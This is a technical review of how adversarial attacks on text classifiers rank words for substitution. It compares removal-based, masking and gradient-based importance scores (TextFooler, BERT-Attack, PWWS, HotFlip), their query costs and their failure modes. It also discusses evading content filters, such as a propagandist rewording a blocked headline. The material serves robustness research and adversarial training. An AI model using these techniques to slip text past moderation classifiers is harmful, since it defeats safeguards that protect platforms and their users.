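# White-box and black-box word-importance estimation in attacks on text classifiers: query cost and fidelity

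## How attacks on text classifiers use word importance

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. An adversarial attack changes a text slightly so that the classifier puts it in a different class, while a person still finds the same meaning in it. Many attacks swap words for near-synonyms. There are too many combinations of swaps to test them all, so the attacker gives each word an importance score, which estimates how much the classifier's output depends on that word. The attacker then ranks the words by score and tries to change them in order, starting with the highest.

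Most attacks score word importance by removal or by gradient. Removal scoring deletes or masks one word at a time and records how much the classifier's confidence falls. It needs only the classifier's outputs, but it requires a separate query for each word. Gradient scoring uses the model's gradients to score every word at once, so it requires access to the model's internals.

### A classifier and a one-word attack

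Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *TextAttack*, a paper on a software toolkit for running such attacks. A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labels the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaces "perfect", it labels the review negative with 100% confidence.

The classifier under attack is the target model. It first splits the review into words or pieces of words and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of numbers that represents the word inside the model. In the standard small version of BERT each vector holds 768 numbers. Layers of computation then combine the embeddings into one raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities:

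p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

where K is the number of classes. The probabilities add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the largest. With two classes this amounts to a threshold at 0.5.

An attacker can learn more from the probabilities than from the label. If swapping a word took the review from 99% positive to 70%, the label would stay the same, but the attacker would know that the word was worth changing. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes an attack that narrowly succeeded. The classifier looked for propaganda techniques in news sentences and flagged one beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" with 94.76% certainty. The attack program tried 26 rewordings. The one that worked replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier then found no propaganda, with 54.65% certainty.

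### Choosing a word, then a replacement

Word-substitution attacks usually alternate between two stages. The attacker selects the word the target model depends on most, then modifies it, and moves on to the next word if the label has not changed. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) call these stages selection and modification in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*.

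TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is the usual template. It scores the words by removal, sorts them, and discards stop words such as "the", whose replacement would wreck the grammar. In the review about the actor, "by" and "the" drop out and three words remain. For the highest-ranked word, the program then

1. collects up to 50 candidate replacements, the nearest words in a space of word embeddings, each with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.7;
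2. drops candidates that are a different part of speech;
3. puts each remaining candidate into the text and drops those for which a separate sentence-encoding model rates the new text as too far from the old;
4. queries the target model with what is left.

If any candidates change the label, the program keeps the one among them that is closest in meaning to the original text and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the confidence in the correct class and moves to the next word in the ranking.

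Ordinary word embeddings place words that occur in similar contexts close together, which puts "fast" beside "slow", as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. TextFooler therefore uses "counter-fitted" embeddings in step 1, adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Other attacks take candidates from a thesaurus or use a language model to fill the gap.

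All these filters are meant to preserve the text's meaning, since the attack is interesting only if the meaning stays the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible rules into four kinds, illustrated with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A rule on semantics forbids "a winter's day". A rule on grammar forbids "Shall I compares thee". A rule on overlap limits how many characters may differ. A rule on suspicion forbids "Am I gonna compare thee", which keeps the meaning but would not pass for the original with any reader.

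Attacks often produce texts that violate the attacks' own constraints, such as preserving the original meaning. When Morris and colleagues asked people to rate how well TextFooler's changes preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. In one example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". After they tightened the thresholds to match human judgment and added a grammar checker, the attack success rate (the share of attacked texts whose predicted class changes) fell from over 80% to under 20%.

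A fall of that size matters when comparing rankings because looser rules admit more candidate replacements, which makes an attack more likely to succeed whatever the order of the words. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complain in *Searching for a Search Method* that papers proposing a new search method often also change the permitted replacements, so readers can't tell which change produced the improvement. A fair test of two rankings uses the same candidates and rules for both.

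### Why the attacker needs an order

The number of possible altered texts follows from a short count. If each of W words has T candidate replacements, then each position has T + 1 options, because the original word may also stay. The choices multiply across positions, and one of the resulting texts is the unaltered original. That leaves

(T + 1)^W − 1

altered texts, the formula that Yoo and colleagues give. For the five-word review, with five candidates per word, it comes to 6^5 − 1 = 7,775, which a patient attacker could test. For a review of 20 words it comes to 6^20 − 1 = 3,656,158,440,062,975. At a thousand texts per second, testing them all would take about 116,000 years.

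Limiting the number of changed words still leaves many possible altered versions, especially for long texts. With at most three changes, the 20-word review has 147,350 altered versions, and a 215-word review has about 205 million.

A ranking reduces the search by fixing the order in advance, so the attacker visits each word only once. With 5 candidates at each of 20 positions, the attacker tests at most 100 texts, plus any needed to produce the ranking. This works because a classifier's decision tends to depend on a few words. On full-length film reviews, Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words on average, about 13 words in a review of typical length. A good order also helps the attacker follow the rules on meaning, since starting with the influential words leaves fewer words to change.

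Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object in *LBA* that this kind of search makes each change before moving to the next position and never revisits it. The search will therefore miss some combinations of words that would work together but that no step-by-step path leads to. Even perfect single-word scores would not remove this weakness, because a ranking scores each word separately.

### What the attacker can see

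A query is one text sent to the target model and the answer it returns. The model answers each query with one forward pass, which computes probabilities from the text's embeddings, layer by layer. A backward pass starts from the loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct label, and works back through the layers to find how a small change in each embedding would affect the loss. One backward pass covers every word in the text, but only someone who has the model can run it. Yoo and Qi (2021) note in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that gradient scoring takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas removal scoring takes an additional forward pass for every word.

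What an attacker can do therefore depends on access, and the literature distinguishes three levels.

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters and compute gradients. A developer testing a model in-house has this access, as does anyone who has downloaded a public model.

With score-based black-box access, also called the soft-label setting, the attacker sees only the model's output probabilities or confidence scores. The attacker can therefore use removal scoring but not gradient scoring.

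In the hard-label (label-only) setting, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Deleting one word usually doesn't change that class, so basic removal scoring reveals almost nothing about which words matter.

Opinions differ on which level of access is realistic. Guo and colleagues hold that most real services return no confidence scores. But the commercial services that Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked in *TextBugger* did return them, and one sentiment service gave separate values for positive, neutral and negative. Przybyła and colleagues consider both white-box and strict black-box access unrealistic for a content filter on a social network. They argue that the operator will not publish the model, but that an outsider can guess a good deal about it because developers everywhere copy the same few designs. Their benchmark, BODEGA, gives the attacker confidence scores, the training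 data and a general description of the model. An attacker with the training data can also build a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and query it without limit.

### Who runs these attacks, and on which texts

Most people who run these attacks are researchers measuring robustness, which is how well a model's accuracy holds up under attack. Newer and larger models are still vulnerable. In tests by Przybyła and colleagues, attacks on the language model GEMMA were up to 27% more successful than attacks on the much smaller BERT. Each query also takes longer on a larger model. Belde and colleagues, who attacked models up to Llama 3, give this as their reason for seeking faster ways to select words.

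Developers use the same attacks for adversarial training, in which they add altered texts that fooled the model to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. This is only practical if the attack is fast. Yoo and Qi timed TextFooler at 17,268 seconds for 1,000 film reviews, or about 17 seconds each. Their training method requires altered versions of a fifth of the training set before each adversarial round. For their 20,000 reviews, that is 4,000 altered texts, which would take TextFooler about 19 hours per round. Developers have white-box access to their own models, so they can use a gradient-based ranking instead.

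Other attackers are real adversaries whose posts a filter keeps removing. Przybyła and colleagues imagine a propagandist whose false headline about approaching radioactive dust is blocked, and who tries again with "coming" in place of "approaching". Every query may cost the attacker money, and Guo and colleagues add that a stream of nearly identical texts may expose them. Attacks have also worked on commercial systems. Li and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on film reviews against sentiment services from Amazon and Microsoft, although their attack could misspell words as well as replace them.

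An adversary also has to get past human readers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people the output of nine word-based attacks. The participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer and put 28.14% in a different class from the original. Some of these differences in class are ordinary disagreement, since they also mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered texts. Participants labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, close to their result on the originals, but only 55.4% of the texts from two attacks that take their replacements from a language model.

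Most experiments use the same few public datasets. The table gives the average text lengths that Belde and colleagues report, and the number of altered versions an average text would have with five candidates per word.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Average length (words) | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (also "MR") | Single sentences from film reviews | 2 | 20 | 3.7 × 10^15 |
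| AG News | Headlines and summaries of news items | 4 | 43 | 2.9 × 10^33 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews of businesses | 2 | 157 | 1.5 × 10^122 |
| IMDB | Full film reviews | 2 | 215 | 2.0 × 10^167 |

The lengths vary a little between papers, presumably because researchers split or sample the texts differently. For Yelp, Jin and colleagues give 152 words, while Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, give 133. Lengths differ much more between datasets. Because removal scoring uses one query per word before the attacker has changed anything, it takes about 20 queries for a Rotten Tomatoes sentence and 215 for an IMDB review. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, a 2026 paper, still measures the target model's sensitivity by removing each word in turn.

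Whether those queries are worthwhile depends on how many queries and how much computation a ranking requires, and on how well it predicts the change in the model's output when the attacker actually removes or replaces the word.

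## Scoring a word by removing or masking it

Removal scoring compares the target model's answers to two texts: the original, and a copy without one word. If y is the class the model assigns to the full text x, and x∖i is the text without its i-th word, then

score(i) = p_y(x) − p_y(x∖i)

The score lies between −1 and 1. A high score means the model is much less confident without the word. A negative score means the model is more confident without the word, so the word was evidence for some other class. Researchers who try to explain models' decisions call the same calculation leave-one-out or occlusion.

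The model in the earlier example was 99% confident that "Perfect performance by the actor" was positive. The table adds invented confidences for the five shortened texts.

| Word deleted | Text sent to the model | Confidence in "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | performance by the actor | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| performance | Perfect by the actor | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| by | Perfect performance the actor | 0.98 | 0.01 |
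| the | Perfect performance by actor | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| actor | Perfect performance by the | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The attacker would start with "perfect", then move to "performance" and "actor". TextFooler drops stop words only after the ranking, so it wastes queries scoring "by" and "the". Its stop-word list also includes "none", a word that can decide a text's class by itself.

### How the main attacks compute it

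Jin and colleagues delete the word, as in the table, but add a second term when the deletion changes the predicted class. If the label goes from y to z, TextFooler's score is

score(i) = [p_y(x) − p_y(x∖i)] + [p_z(x∖i) − p_z(x)]

The second bracket is the new class's gain in confidence. In the example, deleting "perfect" flips the label because confidence in the original label falls to 0.40, below one half. Confidence in "negative" rises from 0.01 to 0.60, so the score becomes 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.18.

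With two classes, the extra term always doubles the score, because any probability one class loses goes to the other. It never changes the ranking, because the words whose deletion flips the label already rank highest, since only their deletion takes the original class's confidence below 0.5.

With more than two classes, the order of the words can change. Suppose a news classifier is 90% confident in "sports". Deleting one word lowers that to 45% and spreads the rest over the other three classes, so "sports" still leads and the word scores 0.45. Deleting another word lowers "sports" to 46% but raises "business" from 4% to 50%. The second word's score is the 0.44 drop plus the 0.46 rise, or 0.90, so it ranks above the first.

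*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents the formula as TextFooler's but reverses the second bracket to p_z(x) − p_z(x∖i). This would give "perfect" a score of 0.59 − 0.59 = 0, the same score as "the". The reversal is probably a misprint, since with two classes it gives zero to every word whose deletion flips the label. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) keeps the original signs but replaces the word with an out-of-vocabulary token instead of deleting it.

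TextFooler's released code also replaces the word with an unknown-word token, although the paper describes deletion. A user of the code repository asked why, worried that the model might split the token into four pieces that would interact with the other words. The reply was that a test of both methods had shown a difference that was "not obvious". The TextAttack toolkit also substitutes an unknown-word token by default, describes that setting as a reimplementation of Jin and colleagues' search, and offers deletion as a separate option. Published TextFooler results may therefore have used either method.

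BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced in *BERT-ATTACK*, replaces the word with the mask token, the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during its original training. It also takes the difference in the raw score z for the class, before softmax, where TextFooler uses the probability:

score(i) = z_y(x) − z_y(x with word i masked)

Raw scores and probabilities can rank words differently, because a probability depends on the gap between the raw scores and not on their level. Take a text with raw scores of 5 for "positive" and 1 for "negative". If masking one word lowers them to 3 and −1, the gap is still 4 and the probability of "positive" doesn't change, but the word's importance is 2 by raw score. If masking another word gives 4.5 and 2.5, the probability falls from 98% to 88%, but the word's importance is only 0.5 by raw score. BERT-Attack would try the first word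 before the second, while an attack that ranked words by probability would try the second first. Ranking by raw score also requires a service that returns raw scores, since probabilities reveal only the gaps between them.

DeepWordBug is older and was designed with recurrent networks in mind, which read a text one word at a time. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, define four scores for it. "Replace-1" is ordinary removal scoring with an unknown-word token. The other three use parts of the text:

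- Temporal head: p_y(words 1 to i) − p_y(words 1 to i−1)
- Temporal tail: p_y(words i to n) − p_y(words i+1 to n)
- Combined: head + λ × tail, where λ is a weight the attacker chooses

For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score compares the classifier's output on "This is definitely my favorite" with its output on "This is definitely my". The tail score does the same with "favorite restaurant" and "restaurant". A recurrent network can produce all the head scores in one forward pass, because it processes every shorter version on the way to the end of the sentence. Gao and colleagues added the tail score because the head score ignores everything after the word. Neither score uses the whole sentence. In "This is not my favorite restaurant", the tail score for "favorite" leaves out "not", so it would still treat the word as praise.

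PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, looks at the replacements as well. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, first compute the saliency S(i), which is the removal score with an unknown-word token. They then try every candidate replacement for the word and record the largest fall in confidence that any of them causes, G(i). The ranking follows the product

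H(i) = softmax(S)_i × G(i)

where softmax turns the saliencies of all the words into positive weights that add up to 1.

Saliency affects the PWWS ranking less than the method's name suggests. Saliencies lie between −1 and 1, so one word's weight can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times another's, and the ratio is usually much smaller. For example, one word might have a saliency of 0.59 and a best replacement that lowers confidence by 0.10, while a second has a saliency of 0.02 and a best replacement that lowers it by 0.20. Without their shared denominator, the scores are e^0.59 × 0.10 = 0.18 and e^0.02 × 0.20 = 0.20. PWWS therefore replaces the second word first, even though removing that word has almost no effect. PWWS mostly ranks words by the effect of actual swaps, which requires querying the model with every candidate replacement.

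### When two words carry the same evidence

A removal score measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when one word is removed and the rest of the text stays the same. If another word supplies the same evidence, confidence may not fall at all.

Take a review that contains both "brilliant" and "wonderful", and a model whose confidence is the larger of two signals, a from the first word and b from the second:

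p(positive) = max(a, b)

If a classifier's confidence is the larger of the signals from "brilliant" and "wonderful", scoring words by deleting them one at a time can miss both. Deleting a word lowers its signal to 0.5, which is no evidence either way. When both signals are 0.95, deleting either word alone leaves the confidence at max(0.5, 0.95) = 0.95, so each word scores 0. Deleting both lowers the confidence to 0.5. The two words that decide the class therefore rank at the bottom, with words like "the".

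If the signals are unequal, say 0.95 for "brilliant" and 0.90 for "wonderful", "brilliant" scores only 0.05, its lead over "wonderful", and "wonderful" still scores 0. Once the attacker has neutralised "brilliant", removing "wonderful" would lower the confidence by 0.40, but a ranking computed at the start doesn't show this. Rescoring the words after each change would reveal it, but requires another round of queries each time. Rescoring doesn't help when both words initially score 0, because the attacker then has no reason to make the first change.

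The reverse case does an attacker little harm. If the model's confidence is the smaller of the two signals, high confidence requires both words, so removing either one causes the full drop in confidence. Both words get high scores, but the attacker has to change only one of them.

Trained models show this kind of redundancy. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a decision about a user's message that does not change when any single word is removed. To test for such cases, the researchers inserted five made-up words into Portuguese training data. One word determined a label alone, two interchangeable words each indicated a second label, and two determined a third label only when they appeared together. The trained model followed the intended pattern only for the interchangeable pair.

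A pairwise Shapley interaction index identified the planted patterns best, with a macro F1 of 0.901, where 1 is perfect. The index measures how the effect of one word depends on whether another is present, averaged over many subsets of the text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* recommends it for detecting redundant evidence, but not for the other two patterns. An attacker would need many queries to compute it, since even deleting each pair of words just once takes 190 queries for a 20-word sentence.

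A milder form of redundancy comes from the probability scale. Suppose each positive word adds 3 to the gap between the raw scores, and nothing else in the text affects it. The table shows how the removal score of one such word changes as the text gains more of them.

| Positive words in the text | Confidence | Confidence without one of them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
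| 2 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Each word contributes as much as before, but the probability is so close to 1 that removing a word barely changes it. A service that rounds its confidences to two decimals would return 1.00 with or without the third word, so the word's score would be zero. Using differences in raw scores, as in BERT-Attack, avoids this problem but doesn't solve the larger-signal case, where the raw score itself doesn't change.

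*Explaining Explanations* (2020) reports a similar pattern in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. As a text gains negative words, the model's output levels off, and each word gets a lower score than it would alone. The paper computes its scores with a different method, but scores for single words evidently run low in strongly worded reviews.

### Unnatural text

Removing a word often leaves unnatural text, and the model's output may reflect that damage more than the missing word. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment model that labels all ungrammatical text negative. The model would label "It's a masterpiece" positive but "It's a" negative, regardless of what the removed word meant. Many words in a positive review would therefore get high scores only because removing them breaks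 the grammar, while the same words would score zero in a negative review.

Placeholder tokens cause a related problem. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared in that training. The model's output for this token therefore depends largely on its design and its random starting weights, and every removal score includes that arbitrary output.

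One remedy is to train the model on text with words removed or masked. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its words removed, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes a similar step, masked fine-tuning, because developers usually mask only 12% or 15% of tokens when pre-training BERT-style models and none when fine-tuning them. An outside attacker can't use this remedy because they can't retrain the target model.

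In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found that removing parts of an input tends to push predictions towards one particular class. They correct for this with a linear adjustment to the raw scores, which needs only the model's outputs. The size of the bias depends strongly on the share of the input removed, so they recommend a separate adjustment for each share. This is mildly reassuring for removal scoring, since one word is only 5% of a 20-word sentence and less than 0.5% of a 215-word review. A bias that was equal for every word wouldn't affect the ranking, but the bias can distort it when removing one word badly damages the sentence and removing another does not.

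Harbecke and Alt's own answer is to fill the gap with words that fit. A language model proposes replacements, and the score compares the original confidence with the average over the proposals:

score(i) = p_y(x) − Σ_w q(w) × p_y(x with w in place of word i)

Here q(w) is the probability that the language model assigns to word w in that position. For "masterpiece", the proposals might include "classic" and "failure".

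Harbecke and Alt correlated the new scores with those from plain deletion within each sentence and found that they differed considerably. The average correlation was 0.60 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 on film-review sentences, and 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The last figure is unsurprising, since deleting a word can itself make a sentence ungrammatical. A low correlation shows that the two methods disagree but not which is better, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general test existed to determine this.

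Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, tested the idea in several ways, using input marginalization, a nearly identical method that another group had already published. One test measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lost on the damaged text. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

| Change to each text | Film-review sentences (about 20 tokens) | Sentence pairs (about 24) | Reading passages (about 299) |
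|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| About half the tokens deleted | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Their text gives the first row as about 1 to 4 points, though the largest figure is closer to 5. With either figure, deleting one token rarely changes the predicted class, and replacing it with a plausible token instead makes little difference.

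The replacements also made the explanations worse by most measures. Pham and colleagues compared the scores with words that people had highlighted as important, and the scores from plain deletion matched those words better on all three datasets. On the reading passages, deletion had an F1 of 0.23, against 0.09 for input marginalization. This evidence is indirect, because people and models may rely on different words. They also retrained the classifier after deleting or replacing the highest-scoring words. Only one of six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and it favoured deletion.

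They trace the failure to predictable words, and the formula shows why. Suppose the language model gives the original word itself a probability of q. Then a share q of the average is simply the original confidence, and the score reduces to

score(i) = (1 − q) × (p_y(x) − average confidence over the other proposals)

In "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the word's score can't exceed 0.0003 however much the classifier relies on it. Input marginalization compares log-odds rather than probabilities, but words that BERT predicts this confidently still score close to zero. Their scores stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer. Such words are not rare, since BERT's first guess was the original word 49% to 65% of the time.

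For a ranking that removes one word at a time, the evidence favours plain deletion. Pham and colleagues' accuracy figures don't prove that deletion scores are undistorted, because confidence can shift a good deal without changing the predicted class, and a ranking uses those smaller shifts. But Harbecke and Alt's alternative of substituting plausible words is worse for an attacker, because it gives low scores to influential words that are easy to guess. Plausible replacements did help slightly in the retraining tests for LIME, an explanation method that removes about half the words at once.

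### Deleting a word is not the same as swapping it

Even an accurate removal score answers a slightly different question from the attacker's. A word-substitution attack puts a near-synonym in the gap, and the fall in confidence from swapping word i for c has two parts:

p_y(x) − p_y(x with c) = [p_y(x) − p_y(x∖i)] + [p_y(x∖i) − p_y(x with c)]

The first bracket is the removal score. The second is the effect of the new word, which removal scoring does not measure. In the example, deleting "perfect" lowers the confidence by 0.59. Replacing it with "spotless" lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0, so the other 0.40 of the drop comes from "spotless", which the model associates with bad reviews. If a synonym had the same effect on the model as "perfect", the second bracket would be −0.59 and the swap would not change the confidence.

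In one example from Harbecke and Alt's experiments, a classifier correctly labelled "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative, and deleting "forced" made little difference. When BERT replaced "forced" with "cold" or "old", the classifier remained almost certain that the text was negative, but its confidence in that label fell to 0.07% with "warm" and 0.014% with "beautiful".

Averaging over a language model's suggestions is also a poor guide for an attacker because the suggestions fit the sentence but need not keep its meaning. An attack's rules would forbid replacing "forced" with "warm", for example. Li, Ma and colleagues make the same point with "I like the cat", where "dog" fits just as well once "cat" is masked. BERT-Attack masks words to score them, but leaves the original word visible when it uses BERT to generate replacements.

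Removing a word approximates some attacks better than others. DeepWordBug misspells words, and a model with a fixed vocabulary treats a misspelled word as unknown, so Replace-1 measures almost exactly the effect the attack will have. The approximation is less accurate for models like BERT, which split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces that are in their vocabulary.

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with an attack that picks the best synonym for each word in the same way but orders the words by saliency alone. On film reviews classified by a convolutional network, PWWS replaced 3.81% of the words, while the saliency order replaced 14.38%, only slightly less than the 15.06% replaced by working from left to right. The differences were smaller on a recurrent network, where PWWS replaced 3.38% and the left-to-right order, at 4.34%, did slightly better than saliency, at 4.68%.

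PWWS gets this advantage by trying the swaps themselves, which also avoids most of the problems with broken sentences. But it tries them one at a time on the original text. In the review where "brilliant" and "wonderful" carry equal signals, swapping either alone gains nothing, so G(i) is zero for both and PWWS, too, ranks them at the bottom.

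## Scoring all words with one gradient

Removal scoring sends the model a new text for each word. An attacker with white-box access can instead use derivatives to calculate how the output would respond to a change in any word of the original text. These derivatives are taken with respect to the numbers in the word's embedding, because those numbers can change by tiny amounts and the word itself can't.

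The gradient g_i for word i is a vector of the same length as the word's embedding e_i. Each number in g_i is the derivative of the model's output with respect to the matching number in e_i. For example, if the output is the confidence in class y and one number in g_i is 0.15, adding 0.01 to the matching number in e_i raises the confidence by about 0.0015.

The attacker could measure these derivatives by nudging one number at a time and rerunning the model. For a 20-word sentence, with 768 numbers per word, that would take 15,360 forward passes. A backward pass finds them all together by using the chain rule. If an embedding affects the output p only through an intermediate value h, then

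dp/de = dp/dh × dh/de

All the words reach the output through the same later layers, so the backward pass goes through each layer once for the whole text. It starts with the derivatives for the last layer, uses them to compute those for the layer before, and continues down to the embeddings. The forward pass has to come first because the derivatives depend on the values each layer produced for this text. A longer text makes both passes slower but doesn't require more of them.

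### The first-order estimate

If an attacker adds a vector d to the embedding of word i and leaves the rest of the text alone, the output changes by roughly the slope times the step:

change in p_y ≈ g_i · d

The dot product g_i · d multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in d and adds up the results. This is the first term of a Taylor expansion, so it is called a first-order estimate. The terms it leaves out contain squares and products of the numbers in d, so they hardly matter when the step d is tiny. In a linear model those terms are zero, so the estimate is exact for a step of any size. Replacing a real word takes a large step, so the estimate can be badly wrong.

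Different choices of d give different scores. If d has a small fixed length ε but can point in any direction, the output changes most when d points along the gradient or directly against it. The size of the change is then ε times the gradient's length, |g_i|. This length therefore measures how sensitive the model is to changes at the word's position, regardless of which replacements exist. It is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish words that support the predicted class from words that count against it.

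To estimate the effect of removing the word, the attacker can set d to −e_i, which turns the embedding into a vector of zeros. The estimated fall in confidence is then

score(i) = g_i · e_i

Researchers call this score gradient times input. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses it in place of removal scoring and reports that it picked the same words as exhaustive removal. But the paper's experiments repeatedly deleted the least important word, while an attacker needs the most important ones.

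Setting a word's embedding to zero also differs slightly from deleting the word, because the position stays in the text and the vocabulary may have no word whose embedding is all zeros. To approximate the masking used in BERT-Attack, an attacker can instead compute g_i · (e_i − e_mask), where e_mask is the mask token's embedding.

The same method works for a particular replacement c. The step is e_c − e_i, and the estimated fall in confidence is

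g_i · (e_i − e_c) = g_i · e_i − g_i · e_c

The first term on the right estimates the effect of removing the old word, and the second accounts for the new word's contribution.

In the table's invented example, a model is 80% confident that a review is positive. The word "charming" has the embedding (2, 1), and the gradient of the confidence with respect to that embedding is (0.15, −0.10).

| Change to "charming" | Step d | Estimated change | Estimated confidence |
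|---|---|---|---|
| Step of length 0.1 in the most damaging direction | (−0.083, 0.055) | −0.018 | 0.782 |
| Zero vector | (−2, −1) | −0.200 | 0.600 |
| "quaint", embedding (0.5, 2) | (−1.5, 1) | −0.325 | 0.475 |
| "delightful", embedding (2.2, 0.8) | (0.2, −0.2) | +0.050 | 0.850 |

The gradient's length is √(0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.18, gradient times input is 0.20, and the score for the best swap is 0.325. By this estimate, replacing the word with "quaint" would flip the label, although removing the word would not.

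The scores can also rank words differently. Suppose "film", with the embedding (2, 3), has the same gradient as "charming". The two words tie on gradient length, but gradient times input for "film" is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, which would put it at the bottom of the ranking. Yet if the rules allow replacing "film" with "flick", whose embedding is (1, 4), the estimated fall is 0.25.

### HotFlip

The estimate for a particular swap comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which first used it to change single characters. *HotFlip* represents each character as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at that character's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. Flipping character a to character b subtracts 1 at a's place and adds 1 at b's, so the estimated change in the loss is the derivative at b minus the derivative at a. Later works, including *OutFlip* (2021), apply the formula to whole words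 by replacing the alphabet with a vocabulary. This gives the same result as using embeddings, because the derivative for a one-hot entry is the gradient g_i multiplied by the embedding of the word at that entry.

HotFlip searches all positions and all replacements for the swap with the largest estimated rise in the loss. This takes one forward pass, one backward pass and many quick dot products. With 20 words and 50 candidates for each, the attacker compares 1,000 swaps without sending the model any of the altered texts. HotFlip can thus estimate the effect of each word's best swap, which PWWS has to measure with queries.

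In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, a character-level news classifier was 57% confident that a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday belonged under "World". Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it 95% confident in "Sci/Tech". To make more than one change, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each flip and uses beam search to keep several promising partial solutions. With ten partial solutions, three flips need at most 30 forward and 30 backward passes. To save time when generating texts for adversarial training, Ebrahimi and colleagues made all the top flips together after the first backward pass.

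HotFlip did much less damage at word level, where Ebrahimi and colleagues set strict rules. A replacement had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original word and be the same part of speech, and stop words could not be replaced. Under these rules, one or two flips fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 texts, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Choosing swaps by gradient works only if at least one permitted swap is good enough to fool the classifier.

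Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TEXTGRAD*, object that HotFlip neglects the choice of where to change the text. HotFlip's search does cover every position, so the objection applies mainly to attacks that need several changes, where the best set of positions may not include the best single one. TEXTGRAD optimises the positions and the replacements together. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, instead separate the two choices. Their version of HotFlip first picks the word piece whose gradient has the largest norm, then looks for a replacement.

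### From a vector to a ranking

An attacker who ranks words by gradient must choose whether to differentiate p_y, the probability the classifier assigns to label y, or the usual training loss, −ln p_y. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of p_y divided by −p_y. Within one text p_y is the same for every word, so ranking by gradient length gives the same order with either choice. For gradient times input, the attacker only has to reverse the sign, because the loss rises as p_y falls.

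With two classes, the gap between the raw scores also gives the same ranking, since

gradient of p_y = p_y × (1 − p_y) × gradient of (z_y − z_other)

The raw score z_y alone may rank words differently, as it can in BERT-Attack. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which describes a defence against hidden triggers in language models, uses the length of the gradient of z_y.

With more than two classes, the gradient of the probability combines the gaps to all the rival classes and gives more weight to the more likely rivals. Hou and colleagues use only the gap to the strongest rival. They prefer it to the usual loss because it falls to zero when the attack succeeds, so their program can then stop damaging the text and improve its fluency.

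The attacker must also reduce each gradient to one number, such as its L2 or L1 length. The L2 length is the ordinary length used above, and it gives the largest effect of a step with a fixed overall length. The L1 length is the sum of the absolute values, which is 0.25 for "charming". It gives the largest effect when each number in the embedding may move by up to a fixed amount. The two lengths can rank gradients differently. For example, (0.3, 0) is longer than (0.2, 0.2) by L2 but shorter by L1.

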